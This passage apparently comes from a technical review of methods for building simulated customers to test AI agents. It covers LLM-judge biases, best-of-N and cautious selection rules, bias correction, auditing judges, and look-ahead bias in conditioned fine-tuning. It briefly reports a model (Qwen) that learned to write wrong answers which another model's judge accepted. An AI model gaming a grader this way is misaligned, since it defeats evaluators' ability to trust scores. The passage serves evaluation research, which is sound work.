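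Five cheaper judges favoured the elaborate answers and found between 50% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 80% of the correct five, with GPT-4o-mini at 56%. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred brief answers. Each frontier judge was tested on only one to three sets of answers, so a small bias could have gone undetected. Several of these judges, including GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.8, still tended to favour whichever answer they saw first, which matters if a developer has the judge compare candidates in pairs.

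GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer in every pair with equal content but marked down obvious padding, so length alone was not what attracted the biased judges. In a simulated customer, the equivalent of elaborate wording might be a message in which the customer describes their impatience at length, like candidate C in the first section. A judge with no length bias on factual questions could still overrate that message, because the judge is prompted to look for impatience and the message contains a lot of it.

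The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's outputs, is less consistent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. They compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of the same answer, so a high ranking that the other judges shared did not count as self-preference. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect.

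Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges did not prefer their own choices when writing style was removed from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and then all ten scored the choices without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher scores on average. But after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between choices (at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores), the difference was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale. Labels did affect the scores. Judges gave the same choices about 0.4 points more when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model".

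These results may differ because judges favour familiar wording, which Ansari's test contained and Chae's did not. Another possible explanation is that a model ranks a medical answer highly because the advice is similar to what the model itself has given. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

Self-preference doesn't change the winner of best-of-N if all the candidates come from one generator and the judge gives each the same bonus. But if the judge favours the candidates most typical of its own writing, the selected customers will sound even more like a language model. Self-preference also matters when the developer pools candidates from several generators or uses the judge to compare two simulators. In either case, the judge should not see the source of each output.

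### Rules that discount extreme scores

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, a developer can select less aggressively by using a smaller N. Best-of-N can make any output up to N times as likely as it was under the generator. If one candidate in 1,000 is a caricature that the judge always ranks first, best-of-N selects a caricature 1.6% of the time at N = 16 and 40% of the time at N = 512.

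Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N gives each candidate a weight of

> max(0, (score − λ) / β)

and selects in proportion to the weights. The constant λ makes the weights average 1, and β sets the caution, with larger values staying closer to the generator's own distribution. Because the weights grow only in proportion to the score and have a maximum, an overrated candidate can't take over as N grows. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's guaranteed quality doesn't fall with more candidates, and that no other rule can guarantee substantially more in the worst case.

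In Huang and colleagues' tests, the cautious rule helped most when the judge was bad. With the weakest reward model, it raised accuracy on the school maths problems by 0.9%, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the two strongest reward models, the rules' accuracies were within one point of each other. The comparison gave the cautious rule an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left N at 8,192.

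Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N against the earlier paper, which Block co-wrote. They measure quality by how often a selected output beats an unselected one, and the judge's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any rule can guarantee. The two papers disagree partly because the earlier one measures average quality, which a rare but disastrous output can lower greatly, whereas such an output counts as only one loss in a comparison.

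Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large, and they offer a simpler remedy. The developer draws N candidates, keeps the top-scoring fraction 1/M, and picks one at random. With N = 512 and M = 16, that means choosing among the top 32. Selection can then make an output at most about M times as probable as before, so the caricature is selected at most about 1.6% of the time instead of 40%. In the model with the irrelevant feature, the selected customer is about 1.8 standard deviations above average on match and 0.9 on the feature, and raising N further does not change either figure.

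This rule is similar to the pass mark recommended earlier for keeping the generator's mixture of customers, but its threshold depends on the candidates' scores. If only 1% of the candidates match the target, most of the top sixteenth will be non-matches. A fixed pass mark may then be better because it can return nothing.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the caution for each prompt according to how the highest scores are spread. If many candidates score close to the maximum, their method uses weights like Huang's. If high scores are rare, it moves towards weights that grow exponentially with the score. In tests on maths and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates, best-of-N eventually lost accuracy and Huang's rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak than Huang's and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-N.

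The adaptive rule suits simulated customers less well. Hsu and colleagues note that its estimate of the spread is unreliable with fewer than about 50 candidates. The estimate also divides by the distance between a score and the maximum, so it fails when a judge gives a candidate 10 out of 10. In addition, the rule selects most aggressively when high scores are rare. If the target behaviour is rare, that is when a lone high score is most likely to be a false positive. The experiments with all these rules used trained reward models instead of prompted LLM judges, so a developer choosing among 16 candidates has little evidence that any of the rules beats a sensible pass mark.

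### Subtracting a known bias

Another approach is to estimate how much a judge rewards length and subtract it. Xu and colleagues show that the judge's own comparisons can't supply this estimate. In the usual model, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on

> (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

where c is the strength of the length bias. Now add 0.3 × length to every answer's quality and reduce c by 0.3. The two changes cancel, so the model predicts exactly the same verdicts. A judge that overrates long answers and a judge that correctly recognises long answers as better leave identical data. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

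Software that reports a "debiased" score relies on an assumption, usually that length is unrelated to quality. The correction works when that assumption holds. In Xu and colleagues' constructed answers, where elaboration was irrelevant by design, it raised the share of correct answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points for the five biased judges and made no difference for most of the frontier judges. On news summaries, where people did prefer longer ones, it lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. The correction would also be risky when the target is an impatient customer, because impatient people often write short messages, and removing the effect of length would remove part of the target behaviour.

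A developer can test whether length sways the judge by having it compare a short and a long version of the same content. Any consistent preference must then come from the length, so the developer can measure the size of the effect. The test requires a feature that the developer can change without changing how well the message fits the target. This is easier for formatting than for the length of an impatient complaint, because length affects how impatient the complaint sounds.

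The other option is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the original scores do. With 10 or more labelled pairs, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each number of labels. It also rejected many corrections that would have helped, approving only 34% of them with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

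### An auditing judge

A second judge that takes no part in selection can measure how much the selecting judge overstates the winner's score, provided that the two judges' errors differ. Suppose the second judge's scores follow the same formula as before, but with a different irrelevant feature whose correlation with the first is r. For the winner of best-of-512, the second judge's score is too high by 0.68 × r on average. This average error is zero if the features are uncorrelated, half the selecting judge's if r is 0.5, and equal to the selecting judge's if r is 1.

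Choosing an auditor from a different model family is sensible, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that mix families. But in Zhou's results, Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of the wrong answers that Qwen had learned to write, so a different family may not be enough. Giving the auditor different information may help more. The auditor could compare selected customers with real transcripts, or answer factual questions about what the customer did, such as whether the customer objected when the agent repeated a question.

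A person also needs to read some of the kept outputs. A random sample of all candidates would contain few of the selecting judge's false positives, while a random sample of the kept outputs would contain them at about the same rate as the whole kept set. If a person reads 100 kept customers and finds that 15 match, the true share is probably within about 7 percentage points of 15%, which is precise enough to show that the judge has failed.

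The auditor's scores are useful only if they don't affect which outputs the developer keeps. If the developer discards the customers that the auditor marks down, or tries several judge prompts and keeps the one that the auditor scores highest, the auditor's scores for the remaining customers will also be too high. The developer will then need another grader to measure the error.

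## Training on conditioned data and the bias it brings

With conditioned fine-tuning, the developer does not have to sample and judge hundreds of candidates for each impatient customer. A model's judgement still affects the result, because a model writes the labels used to train the generator.

### From conversation logs to a customer on request

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Collect real conversations between users and a deployed agent.
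2. Give each finished conversation to a labelling model, which describes the user, for example as "easily frustrated, writes short messages, wants a morning flight".
3. Put the description in front of the conversation.
4. Train the generator to predict the user's messages from the description and the conversation so far.
5. To run a test, supply a description and connect the generator to the new agent.

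Step 4 minimises

> − Σ log P(next token of the user's message | description, conversation so far)

where the sum covers only the user's tokens. The generator reads the description and the agent's messages but does not learn to write them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Know You First and Be You Better*, followed this recipe with 94,874 conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-4o extracted facts such as age, location and goals from each conversation, along with personality traits and language style, and turned them into a short prose description. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) uses a much narrower label, training simulated users to follow a stated intent. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) applies the recipe to Chinese business calls, with a simulator that relies on 72,296 profiles extracted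 from real calls.

Developers check these labels. Wang and colleagues scored their descriptions at 86.9 out of 100 for whether the conversation supported the stated facts, and at 82.2 for whether the description accounted for the user's messages. But a label can score well on both checks and still describe behaviour that the original agent caused.

More careful labelling could make this worse. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a single reading often produced generic descriptions, so it refined each one in rounds. A simulator acts out the description, and a reasoning model compares the result with the real conversation and rewrites the description to bring the two closer. Because the simulated assistant follows the original assistant's strategy throughout, adding behaviour that the original assistant provoked to the description can make the simulation match the real conversation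 better.

### Labels that depend on the agent

Look-ahead bias can appear in a simulated customer's first message. In a transcript from Tennenholtz and colleagues, a real shopper opens by asking for fashionable winter boots, and asks for a shorter pair only after seeing over-the-knee pairs. A simulator trained on whole-conversation labels opens by asking for black, waterproof, mid-calf boots for under $150 that can handle heavy snow.

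Their recommender example shows how this affects a test. A customer makes a vague request, the agent recommends item 1 or item 0, and the customer buys it or leaves. Customers buy 80% of the time when the agent recommends item 1 and 20% of the time when it recommends item 0. The old agent recommended each item equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. Each conversation's label is its outcome, "purchase" or "no purchase".

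The developer now tests a new agent that always recommends item 1 and has a true success rate of 80%. But a simulated customer with the "purchase" label buys whatever the agent recommends, and one with the other label always leaves. If the developer assigns labels in the same proportions as in the logs, the simulated success rate is 50%, so the simulation doesn't show the improvement.

| Conversation | Old agent, real | Old agent, simulated | New agent, real | New agent, simulated | Simulated ÷ real |
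|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, purchase | 40% | 25% | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Item 1, no purchase | 10% | 25% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Item 0, purchase | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Item 0, no purchase | 40% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.625 |

The simulator is already wrong with the old agent. Its overall success rate of 50% is correct, but it does not reproduce the connection between the recommendation and the purchase. A developer who validated it by comparing success rates on the old agent would not notice the error.

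The ratios in the last column come from what Tennenholtz and colleagues call Theorem 1. Write τ for a whole conversation, z for its label, h for the conversation before turn t, u for the user's message at that turn and a for the agent's reply. Then

> P_sim(τ) / P(τ) = average over z of ∏ₜ [ P_old(z | h, u) / P_old(z | h, u, a) ]

Here P_old is a probability in the old agent's logs, and the average is over the labels that the labeller might give to τ. Each turn contributes a factor equal to the chance of the label just before the agent replies, divided by its chance just after. For a purchase of item 1, the chance of the "purchase" label is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after it, so the first turn contributes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The customer's decision then settles the label, so the second turn contributes a factor of 1.

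The formula follows from how the generator is trained. Training makes it more likely to produce messages that fit the label, which correctly accounts for what the user's messages reveal about the outcome. The agent's replies also change the chance of the outcome, but the new agent isn't given the label, so its replies don't adjust to it and their effect on the probability is left out. The new agent doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so neither more logs of the old agent nor a larger generator would remove the error.

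This problem was already known in reinforcement learning. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied models that learn to predict which action preceded a desired outcome. In their example, a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A model told to earn 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, because the episodes that earned 1 in its training data include only the gambles that paid off. Paster and colleagues proved that such a model can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target gives no extra information about how the environment (for a simulated customer, the agent) responds to its actions.

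### How the mismatch grows with length

The same label can also cover a different mix of requests when the agent changes. In the example of requests A and B from the section on distributions, A made up two-thirds of the successful conversations with an accommodating agent and five-sixths with a strict one. A simulator trained on the accommodating agent's logs therefore writes too few A requests when the developer asks for successful conversations with the strict agent.

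A developer could try to correct for this by weighting each simulated conversation. The weight is the probability of the customer's messages under the correct distribution for the new agent, divided by their probability under the simulator. It is 1.25 for request A and 0.5 for request B. These weights average 1 over the simulator's outputs, and their variance is

> 2/3 × (1.25 − 1)² + 1/3 × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125

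In a longer conversation, each turn multiplies the weight by another such factor. Theorem 2 of Tennenholtz and colleagues shows that if every turn's factor has a variance of at least η, the variance of the final weight after T turns is at least

> (1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.125, this value is 0.8 after 5 turns, 2.2 after 10 and 9.5 after 20. By the usual effective-sample-size rule for weighted samples, 1,000 simulated conversations of 20 turns would be equivalent to at most about 95 sampled from the correct distribution. The paper calls this failure controllability collapse.

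Tennenholtz and colleagues claim too much when they write that testing a new agent guarantees a positive η. If the new agent differs only in ways unrelated to the label, the factors all equal 1. A turn also adds nothing once the outcome is settled. The theorem describes what happens if the mismatch persists, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

### Tests on unfamiliar agents

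For those experiments, they used conversations in which paid participants shopped for shoes with assistants of different styles. Simulators trained on conversations with nine agents and then talked to four others that were absent from the training data. One of the four, the "Efficient Matchmaker", had to answer in at most 40 words and without pleasantries. This table gives the average number of words per customer message:

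| Agent | People | Simulator with whole-conversation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert (dry, technical) | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Empathetic Listener | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| Efficient Matchmaker (terse) | 11.7 | 25.4 |
| Enthusiastic Rambler | 12.4 | 8.6 |

People wrote messages of about the same length to all four agents, while the simulator's messages were almost three times as long with one agent as with another. Simulated customers also showed urgency or impatience with the terse agent more often than real customers did (22.4% compared with 6.1%). Real customers were, if anything, slightly less impatient with this agent than with the other three, so a developer relying on the simulator would wrongly conclude that terse replies annoy customers.

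Some of the excess negativity appeared before the terse agent had replied. In their first message, 8.9% of simulated customers expressed a negative emotion, compared with 5.2% of people. By the fifth turn, the figures were 25.9% and 11.9%.

Tennenholtz and colleagues used the variance in total words per customer as a stand-in for the variance in Theorem 2. The simulator's variance was 1.76 times that of real people in two-turn conversations, and the ratio rose steadily with length to 7.19 at six or more turns. The evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest, because the 95% intervals are wide (0.34 to 3.00 for two turns and 1.18 to 16.27 for six or more). The calculation also appears to pool the four agents. If so, some of the variance comes from differences between agents, since the average was 28 words with one and 92 with another.

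They also tested the theorem more directly. They trained one classifier on the old agents' logs and another on real conversations with the four test agents, each to predict the label from an unfinished conversation. They estimated the weight from the two predictions. Its variance rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five, with much narrower intervals. With simulators based on Qwen3-32B instead of Gemini 2.5, the variance rose from 0.19 to 3.81.

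### Three remedies

#### Traits fixed beforehand

The simplest remedy is to use only labels fixed before the conversation began, such as the customer's age or original goal. Knowing such a trait, like the short temper discussed earlier, adds no information about the agent's next reply, so every factor in Theorem 1 equals 1.

Getting such labels is harder. Tennenholtz and colleagues tried "cognitive profiles", which cover traits such as expertise and familiarity with AI. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still inferred these from finished conversations, and the labelling prompt also covered the user's tone, with options including "adversarial" and "urgent". The agent may well have caused an adversarial tone. The profiles therefore only approximate the remedy, and simulators trained on them showed poor adherence. A questionnaire completed before the conversation would be a safer source, as would the same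 person's conversations with other agents.

#### States that change turn by turn

Another remedy is to label each of the user's messages separately, showing the labeller only the conversation up to that point. The labeller notes the user's emotion, mental load and unstated intent in at most 30 words. The generator learns to write this note before the message, so when it talks to a new agent, it produces its own notes at each turn. *UserLM-R1* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with one profile that stays fixed and another that changes every turn.

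The notes can't contain information about the agent's later replies, so they don't introduce look-ahead bias. But the developer can no longer specify a particular customer, because the generator determines how the customer feels.

Tennenholtz and colleagues restore some control by giving the simulator a starting mood and a rule for how that mood changes, both fixed in advance. One rule makes patience fall quickly when the agent misunderstands or rambles. They ran 500 conversations with each agent and counted how often the customer became frustrated:

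| Agent | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Average-patience rule | Low-patience rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Empathetic Listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Efficient Matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic Rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

The outcome label produced about the same amount of frustration with every agent, so the developer can't tell which agent calms people down. The low-patience rule produced clear differences between agents, but we don't know whether those differences are correct, because the experiment has no matching group of real people with low patience. Oddly, low patience made no difference with the Empathetic Listener.

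#### Telling the simulator which agent it faces

The developer can also add the agent's system prompt to the simulator's input, both in training and in use. The simulator can then learn that "frustrated" corresponds to different messages with different agents. With the terse agent, this cut the average message from 25.4 words to 13.2. This method requires access to the agent's prompt, which an outside tester may not have, and the simulator has to generalise from the few agents in its training data.

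Knowing the agent does not solve the recommender problem either. The share of simulated purchases still equals the share of customers the developer labels "purchase". To get 80%, the developer would have to know that the new agent sells to 80% of customers, which is what they are trying to find out.

Combining the agent's prompt with turn-by-turn states worked best:

| Simulator | Word-count variance relative to people, 2 turns | The same, 6 or more turns | Variance of the weight, 5 turns |
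|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation label | 1.76 | 7.19 | 5.14 |
| Whole-conversation label and agent's prompt | 1.28 | 2.14 | 0.94 |
| Turn-by-turn states | 1.14 | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| Turn-by-turn states and agent's prompt | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.05 |

The combined simulator also wrote 11.8 words per message to the terse agent, almost the same as people did. The values in the last column are not quite comparable, because the weights for the bottom two rows refer to the turn-by-turn states instead of a label for the whole conversation.

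A more important gap is that the tests on unfamiliar agents do not include a simulator with no labels. Such a simulator would also avoid look-ahead bias, since it has no label to cause it. The good results for turn-by-turn states may therefore come largely from giving up control over the outcome, and the experiment can't show how much the states themselves contribute.

### Selecting conversations with the new agent

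Selecting whole conversations should avoid look-ahead bias, provided that the developer generates the candidates with the new agent and that the generator and the judge are accurate. This is an inference from Tennenholtz and colleagues' definitions, as they do not compare selection with fine-tuning on this bias.

In the recommender example, the developer would use a generator trained without labels, which has learned that customers buy item 1 with 80% probability. The developer runs 1,000 conversations with the new agent, and the judge keeps the 800 or so that end in a purchase. These conversations follow the correct distribution for the new agent because each customer reacted to that agent's recommendation. The 80% acceptance rate is also a direct estimate of the agent's success rate. With the old agent, the acceptance rate would have been 50%.

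If the judge makes mistakes, the acceptance rate needs a correction:

> true rate = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge in the previous section, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, would accept 73% of these conversations, and the formula corrects that to 80%. The correction is essential for rare outcomes. When 1% of customers threatened to cancel, that judge's acceptance rate was almost six times too high. With best-of-N, the developer can instead count how many of the N candidates reach a pass mark.

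The developer has to run new conversations for every agent, because selecting from old transcripts would bring back the old agent's influence. Using a generator trained on whole-conversation labels would do the same.

An unlabelled generator also has to respond sensibly to replies unlike any in its training data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a simulator trained on WildChat-1M, whose conversations involve only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and end in May 2024. It also describes a second simulator, built from later conversations with other assistants to test whether the results would carry over. Selection can't fix a generator that reacts wrongly to new agents, but better training data can reduce this ordinary failure to generalise.

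Turn-by-turn selection works differently when the target is an outcome, such as a customer giving up. Suppose that at each of five turns, the customer gives up in 2% of the generator's messages if the agent is good and in 10% if the agent is bad. The judge picks such a message whenever one is among the candidates.

| Selection at each turn | Customers who give up, good agent | Customers who give up, bad agent |
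|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 41% |
| Best-of-16 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Best-of-64 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

With enough candidates, nearly every customer gives up no matter what the agent does, much as the label "ends frustrated" produced frustration with every agent. A developer who wants to compare agents should use turn-by-turn selection only for traits, such as a short temper, and let the conversation determine the outcome.

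### Errors in labels and errors in selection

A labeller makes the same kinds of mistake as a judge. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, give the effect on a generator that learns its training data perfectly:

> P(output | given label) = Σ P(true label | given label) × P(output | true label)

where the sum covers all the possible true labels. The generator reproduces the mixture that the labeller created. Their work concerns image generators, and *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) reached the same conclusion for an older kind of model. The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label.

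Suppose 1% of logged customers threaten to cancel, and the labeller has the same error rates as the judge above. Then only 15% of the conversations labelled as threats will contain one, as with the customers the judge kept, and a generator trained on them will produce a threat only 15% of the time when asked for one. Fine-tuning therefore has the same problem with rare targets, and helps only if the target is more common in the logs than in the generator's outputs.

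Missed matches do more harm in training than in selection, where random misses only increase the number of samples needed. If a labeller misses half of the threats, it labels those customers as ordinary, and the trained generator then produces some threatening customers when the developer asks for a calm one. False positives are also easier to remove after selection, because the developer can read the kept transcripts and delete the bad ones. Removing their effect from a trained generator requires correcting the labels and retraining.

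One advantage of fine-tuning over best-of-N here is that labelling errors don't grow with the number of outputs the way a judge's errors grow with N. This is because the generator samples from what it has learned instead of searching for the highest score.

Na and colleagues can recover the correct distribution by reweighting during training if they know how often each true label is recorded as each wrong one. This works for a fixed list of categories, but it would be hard to apply to prose descriptions of customers, which have no such list.

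Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by corrupting the turn-by-turn states in their training data. They compared the states predicted by simulators trained on this data with the emotions real shoppers had reported, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections.

| Corruption of the training labels | F1 | Word-count variance relative to people, 5 turns |
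|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.02 |
| 10% swapped at random | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| 20% swapped at random | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 30% swapped at random | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| 20% shifted from negative to neutral | 0.56 | 1.31 |

All these variances are far below the 4.89 that uncorrupted whole-conversation labels produced at the same length. The differences within the table are less certain, because the 95% interval for the uncorrupted simulator runs from 0.59 to 1.90.

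The test suggests only that errors in turn-by-turn states do not make the amount customers write much more erratic. The results for the states themselves are less reassuring, because F1 fell by more than a quarter with 30% corruption. The simulator could therefore write a normal amount of text while getting the customer's mood wrong. Tennenholtz and colleagues did not corrupt any whole-conversation labels, which a developer would need to request an impatient customer from the start.

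## A direct comparison on simulated users

Tennenholtz and colleagues also tested selection and conditioned fine-tuning on the same task, and fine-tuning did much better. The best of 512 whole conversations scored 0.34 out of 1 for matching the target persona, while a fine-tuned simulator scored 0.77 with a single conversation. Their conclusion that selection "fails completely" is too strong, because their set-up made matching conversations extremely rare.

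### How the test worked

The data came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, limited to those with several user messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each finished conversation and wrote a target consisting of a persona and a goal. The persona covered the user's tone, technical knowledge and wordiness, along with rules such as how the user corrects mistakes and what makes them lose patience. The goal covered what the user wanted, all their requirements, and what would count as success.

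The prompted simulator was an off-the-shelf model, and the fine-tuned simulator was a Gemini 2.5 model trained on conversations labelled with these targets. The untargeted simulator had the same kind of training but was never given a target. All three exchanged messages with a stand-in for the chatbot, another Gemini 2.5 model trained on the chatbot's side of WildChat.

In the selection method, the untargeted simulator generated several candidates and a judge picked the one closest to the target. The paper calls this rejection sampling, but it is best-of-N sampling.

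The results include two measures of adherence. Persona match is an LLM judge's score, averaged over conversations. Embedding similarity compares text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so it doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

| Method | N | Model calls per conversation | Embedding similarity | Persona match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-by-turn selection | 2 | 20.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
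| Turn-by-turn selection | 4 | 37.77 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Turn-by-turn selection | 8 | 74.59 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Turn-by-turn selection | 16 | 144.78 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Turn-by-turn selection | 64 | 573.79 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Whole-conversation selection | 16 | 56.8 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Whole-conversation selection | 256 | 908.8 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Whole-conversation selection | 512 | 1,817.6 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Conditioned fine-tuning | 1 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

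The 95% intervals are narrow, at most 0.03 either way, so luck can't explain the gap between selection and fine-tuning.

With 16 candidates, the two forms of selection did about equally well. Turn-by-turn selection improved little with more than 16, probably because the user's first message sets the topic. With 64 candidates per turn, the judge has only 64 openings to choose from, and if none is about the right subject, its later choices can't correct that.

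### What the call counts include

By these counts, selecting among 512 conversations takes about 300 times as many model calls as fine-tuning. As noted in the section on costs, the counts for whole conversations seem to leave out the agent and the judge. The fine-tuning count of 6 also leaves out the agent, since that simulator averaged 6.01 turns. Adding one agent reply per turn and one judgment per candidate gives roughly 4,150 calls against 12, a ratio of about 345, so the omission hardly affects the comparison.

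The turn-by-turn counts are harder to interpret. If they cover only the simulator's messages, the conversations averaged nine or ten user turns, more than twice as many as real ones. If they cover every candidate message, judgment and agent reply, each turn takes 2N + 1 calls, and the conversations averaged between 4.0 and 4.5 turns at every value of N. The second reading is more likely because its averages are close to the real one of 4.31. In that case the turn-by-turn counts are complete, and best-of-16 takes about 145 calls when selecting turn by turn and 130 when selecting whole conversations.

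These counts exclude the preparation of the fine-tuned simulator. The untargeted simulator needed training too, so the extra work of fine-tuning in this experiment was mainly labelling. Training ran for 3,000 steps of 64 examples each, so it used at most 192,000 labelled conversations. Even if each label needed its own call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, fine-tuning would have used fewer calls overall than best-of-512 after about 47 simulated conversations. Fine-tuning would take more work for a developer who already has a suitable generator but no conversation logs, because they would have to collect the logs first.

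### Adherence beside fidelity

This table adds the fidelity figures for the same kind of target:

| | People | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona match | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 | not given |
| User turns | 4.31 | 7.85 | 6.01 | 3.55 |
| Words per message | 113 | 75 | 85 | 86 |
| Highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 38.5% | 24.6% | 11.3% |
| Entropy of adherence scores | 1.04 | 0.728 | 1.646 | not given |

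Prompting gave the highest adherence but the worst fidelity on measures other than entropy. The prompted simulator took more turns than people did and made highly detailed requests more than three times as often. Fine-tuning distorted the conversations less, though it still doubled the share of highly detailed requests.

A likely cause of the excess detail is look-ahead bias, since the target lists requirements that the real user mentioned only gradually. Long conversations are not the cause. In another test, the target summarised how the whole conversation had gone, and the prompted simulator was told to stay within four turns. It averaged 4.45 turns, but 38.2% of its conversations still contained highly detailed requests.

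Prompting's lead over fine-tuning on adherence depends on the target. Prompting scored 0.85 and fine-tuning 0.82 with the summaries of whole conversations, but 0.90 and 0.56 with cognitive profiles. Tennenholtz and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 regrade the conversations. For the persona and goal targets, it scored people at 0.82, the prompted simulator at 0.85 and the fine-tuned one at 0.69. The order is the same as with Gemini, but the prompted simulator's lead over people shrank from 0.07 to 0.03.

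The entropy figures need more caution. Tennenholtz and colleagues sort the conversations by adherence score and calculate

> − Σ q × log q

where q is the share of conversations with each score. They interpret the prompted simulator's low value as a collapse in the diversity of behaviour. But the formula measures how widely the scores are spread, and says nothing directly about how varied the conversations are. A simulator that matched every target perfectly would have an entropy of zero, even if no two of its conversations were alike. The prompted simulator's 0.728 may therefore mostly restate its 0.96 for persona match. Likewise, the fine-tuned simulator's 1.646 shows that it followed some targets much better than others, which isn't an advantage.

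The last column shows what selection might have produced. The untargeted simulator made highly detailed requests almost exactly as often as people did. If selection preserved that rate, the selected conversations would be more realistic in this respect than those from either alternative. They would also have the simulator's faults, such as ending too early and refining a request over several messages in only 32.3% of conversations, compared with 48.4% for people.

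However, the paper's tables of turns, word counts, requests and entropy don't include the selected conversations, and selection could easily have changed these features. A target with six requirements is easier to match in a long, detailed conversation than in a short one, so the judge may have picked conversations with the same faults as the prompted ones.

### Why selection scored so low

Tennenholtz and colleagues describe selection's adherence as "near-zero" even with 512 candidates, but their own figure is 0.34, and it was still rising. Between 16 and 256 candidates, each doubling added about 0.04 to persona match, and the final doubling to 512 added 0.09. If every further doubling added 0.09, selection would need about 14,000 conversations per target to reach 0.77. If each added 0.04, it would need about 880,000. Few developers could generate even the smaller number for each target,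 so fine-tuning is clearly the better choice for this task with this generator.

The choice of generator strongly affects this comparison. The untargeted simulator apparently wasn't given the user's goal, and WildChat users ask for everything from debugging to fan fiction. If the target is a beginner who wants to fix an indentation error in a Python loop, almost all of the 512 candidates will be about something else, and the judge has to find one with the right topic, requirements and personality. The fine-tuned simulator had the topic and requirements in its prompt. With two candidates per turn, persona match was 0.01, which fits this explanation, since a generator given the topic should have scored higher by chance.

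As a hypothetical example, if 1 in 1,000 conversations had the right goal and 1 in 10 of those had the right persona, finding a match would take 10,000 conversations on average. Putting the goal in the generator's prompt would reduce that to 10. A developer testing a flight-booking agent would normally put the trip in the prompt and use the judge only to select for impatience, so the WildChat result is weak evidence of how well that would work.

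The scores also suggest that some targets were much rarer than others. If persona match were the share of conversations that match, and every target had the same match rate *p*, a score of 0.09 with 16 candidates would imply a *p* of about 0.6%, and 256 candidates should have produced a match 78% of the time. The actual score with 256 was 0.25. A few common requests probably supplied most of the early successes, while many targets had no good candidate even among 512. This check is rough because the judge gives graded scores, so an average of 0.34 could come from a third of the conversations matching fully or from nearly all of them matching a little.

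#### Generators that know the goal

Gul and colleagues also used WildChat, but they told each simulator the user's goal in a short statement. Their own fine-tuned simulator, UserLM-2.0-SFT, produced a usable conversation 27.8% of the time under the joint standard described in the first section, so sampling until one passed would take 3.6 conversations on average. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the rate to 46.2%, which lowers the average to 2.2 conversations. With prompted GPT-5.6-Sol, the average would be about 15.

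| Simulator | Usable conversations | Average attempts per usable conversation | Simulator cost per 100 usable conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 6.7% | 15 | $205.20 |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned | 13.0% | 7.7 | $0.16 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT, fine-tuned | 27.8% | 3.6 | $0.19 |
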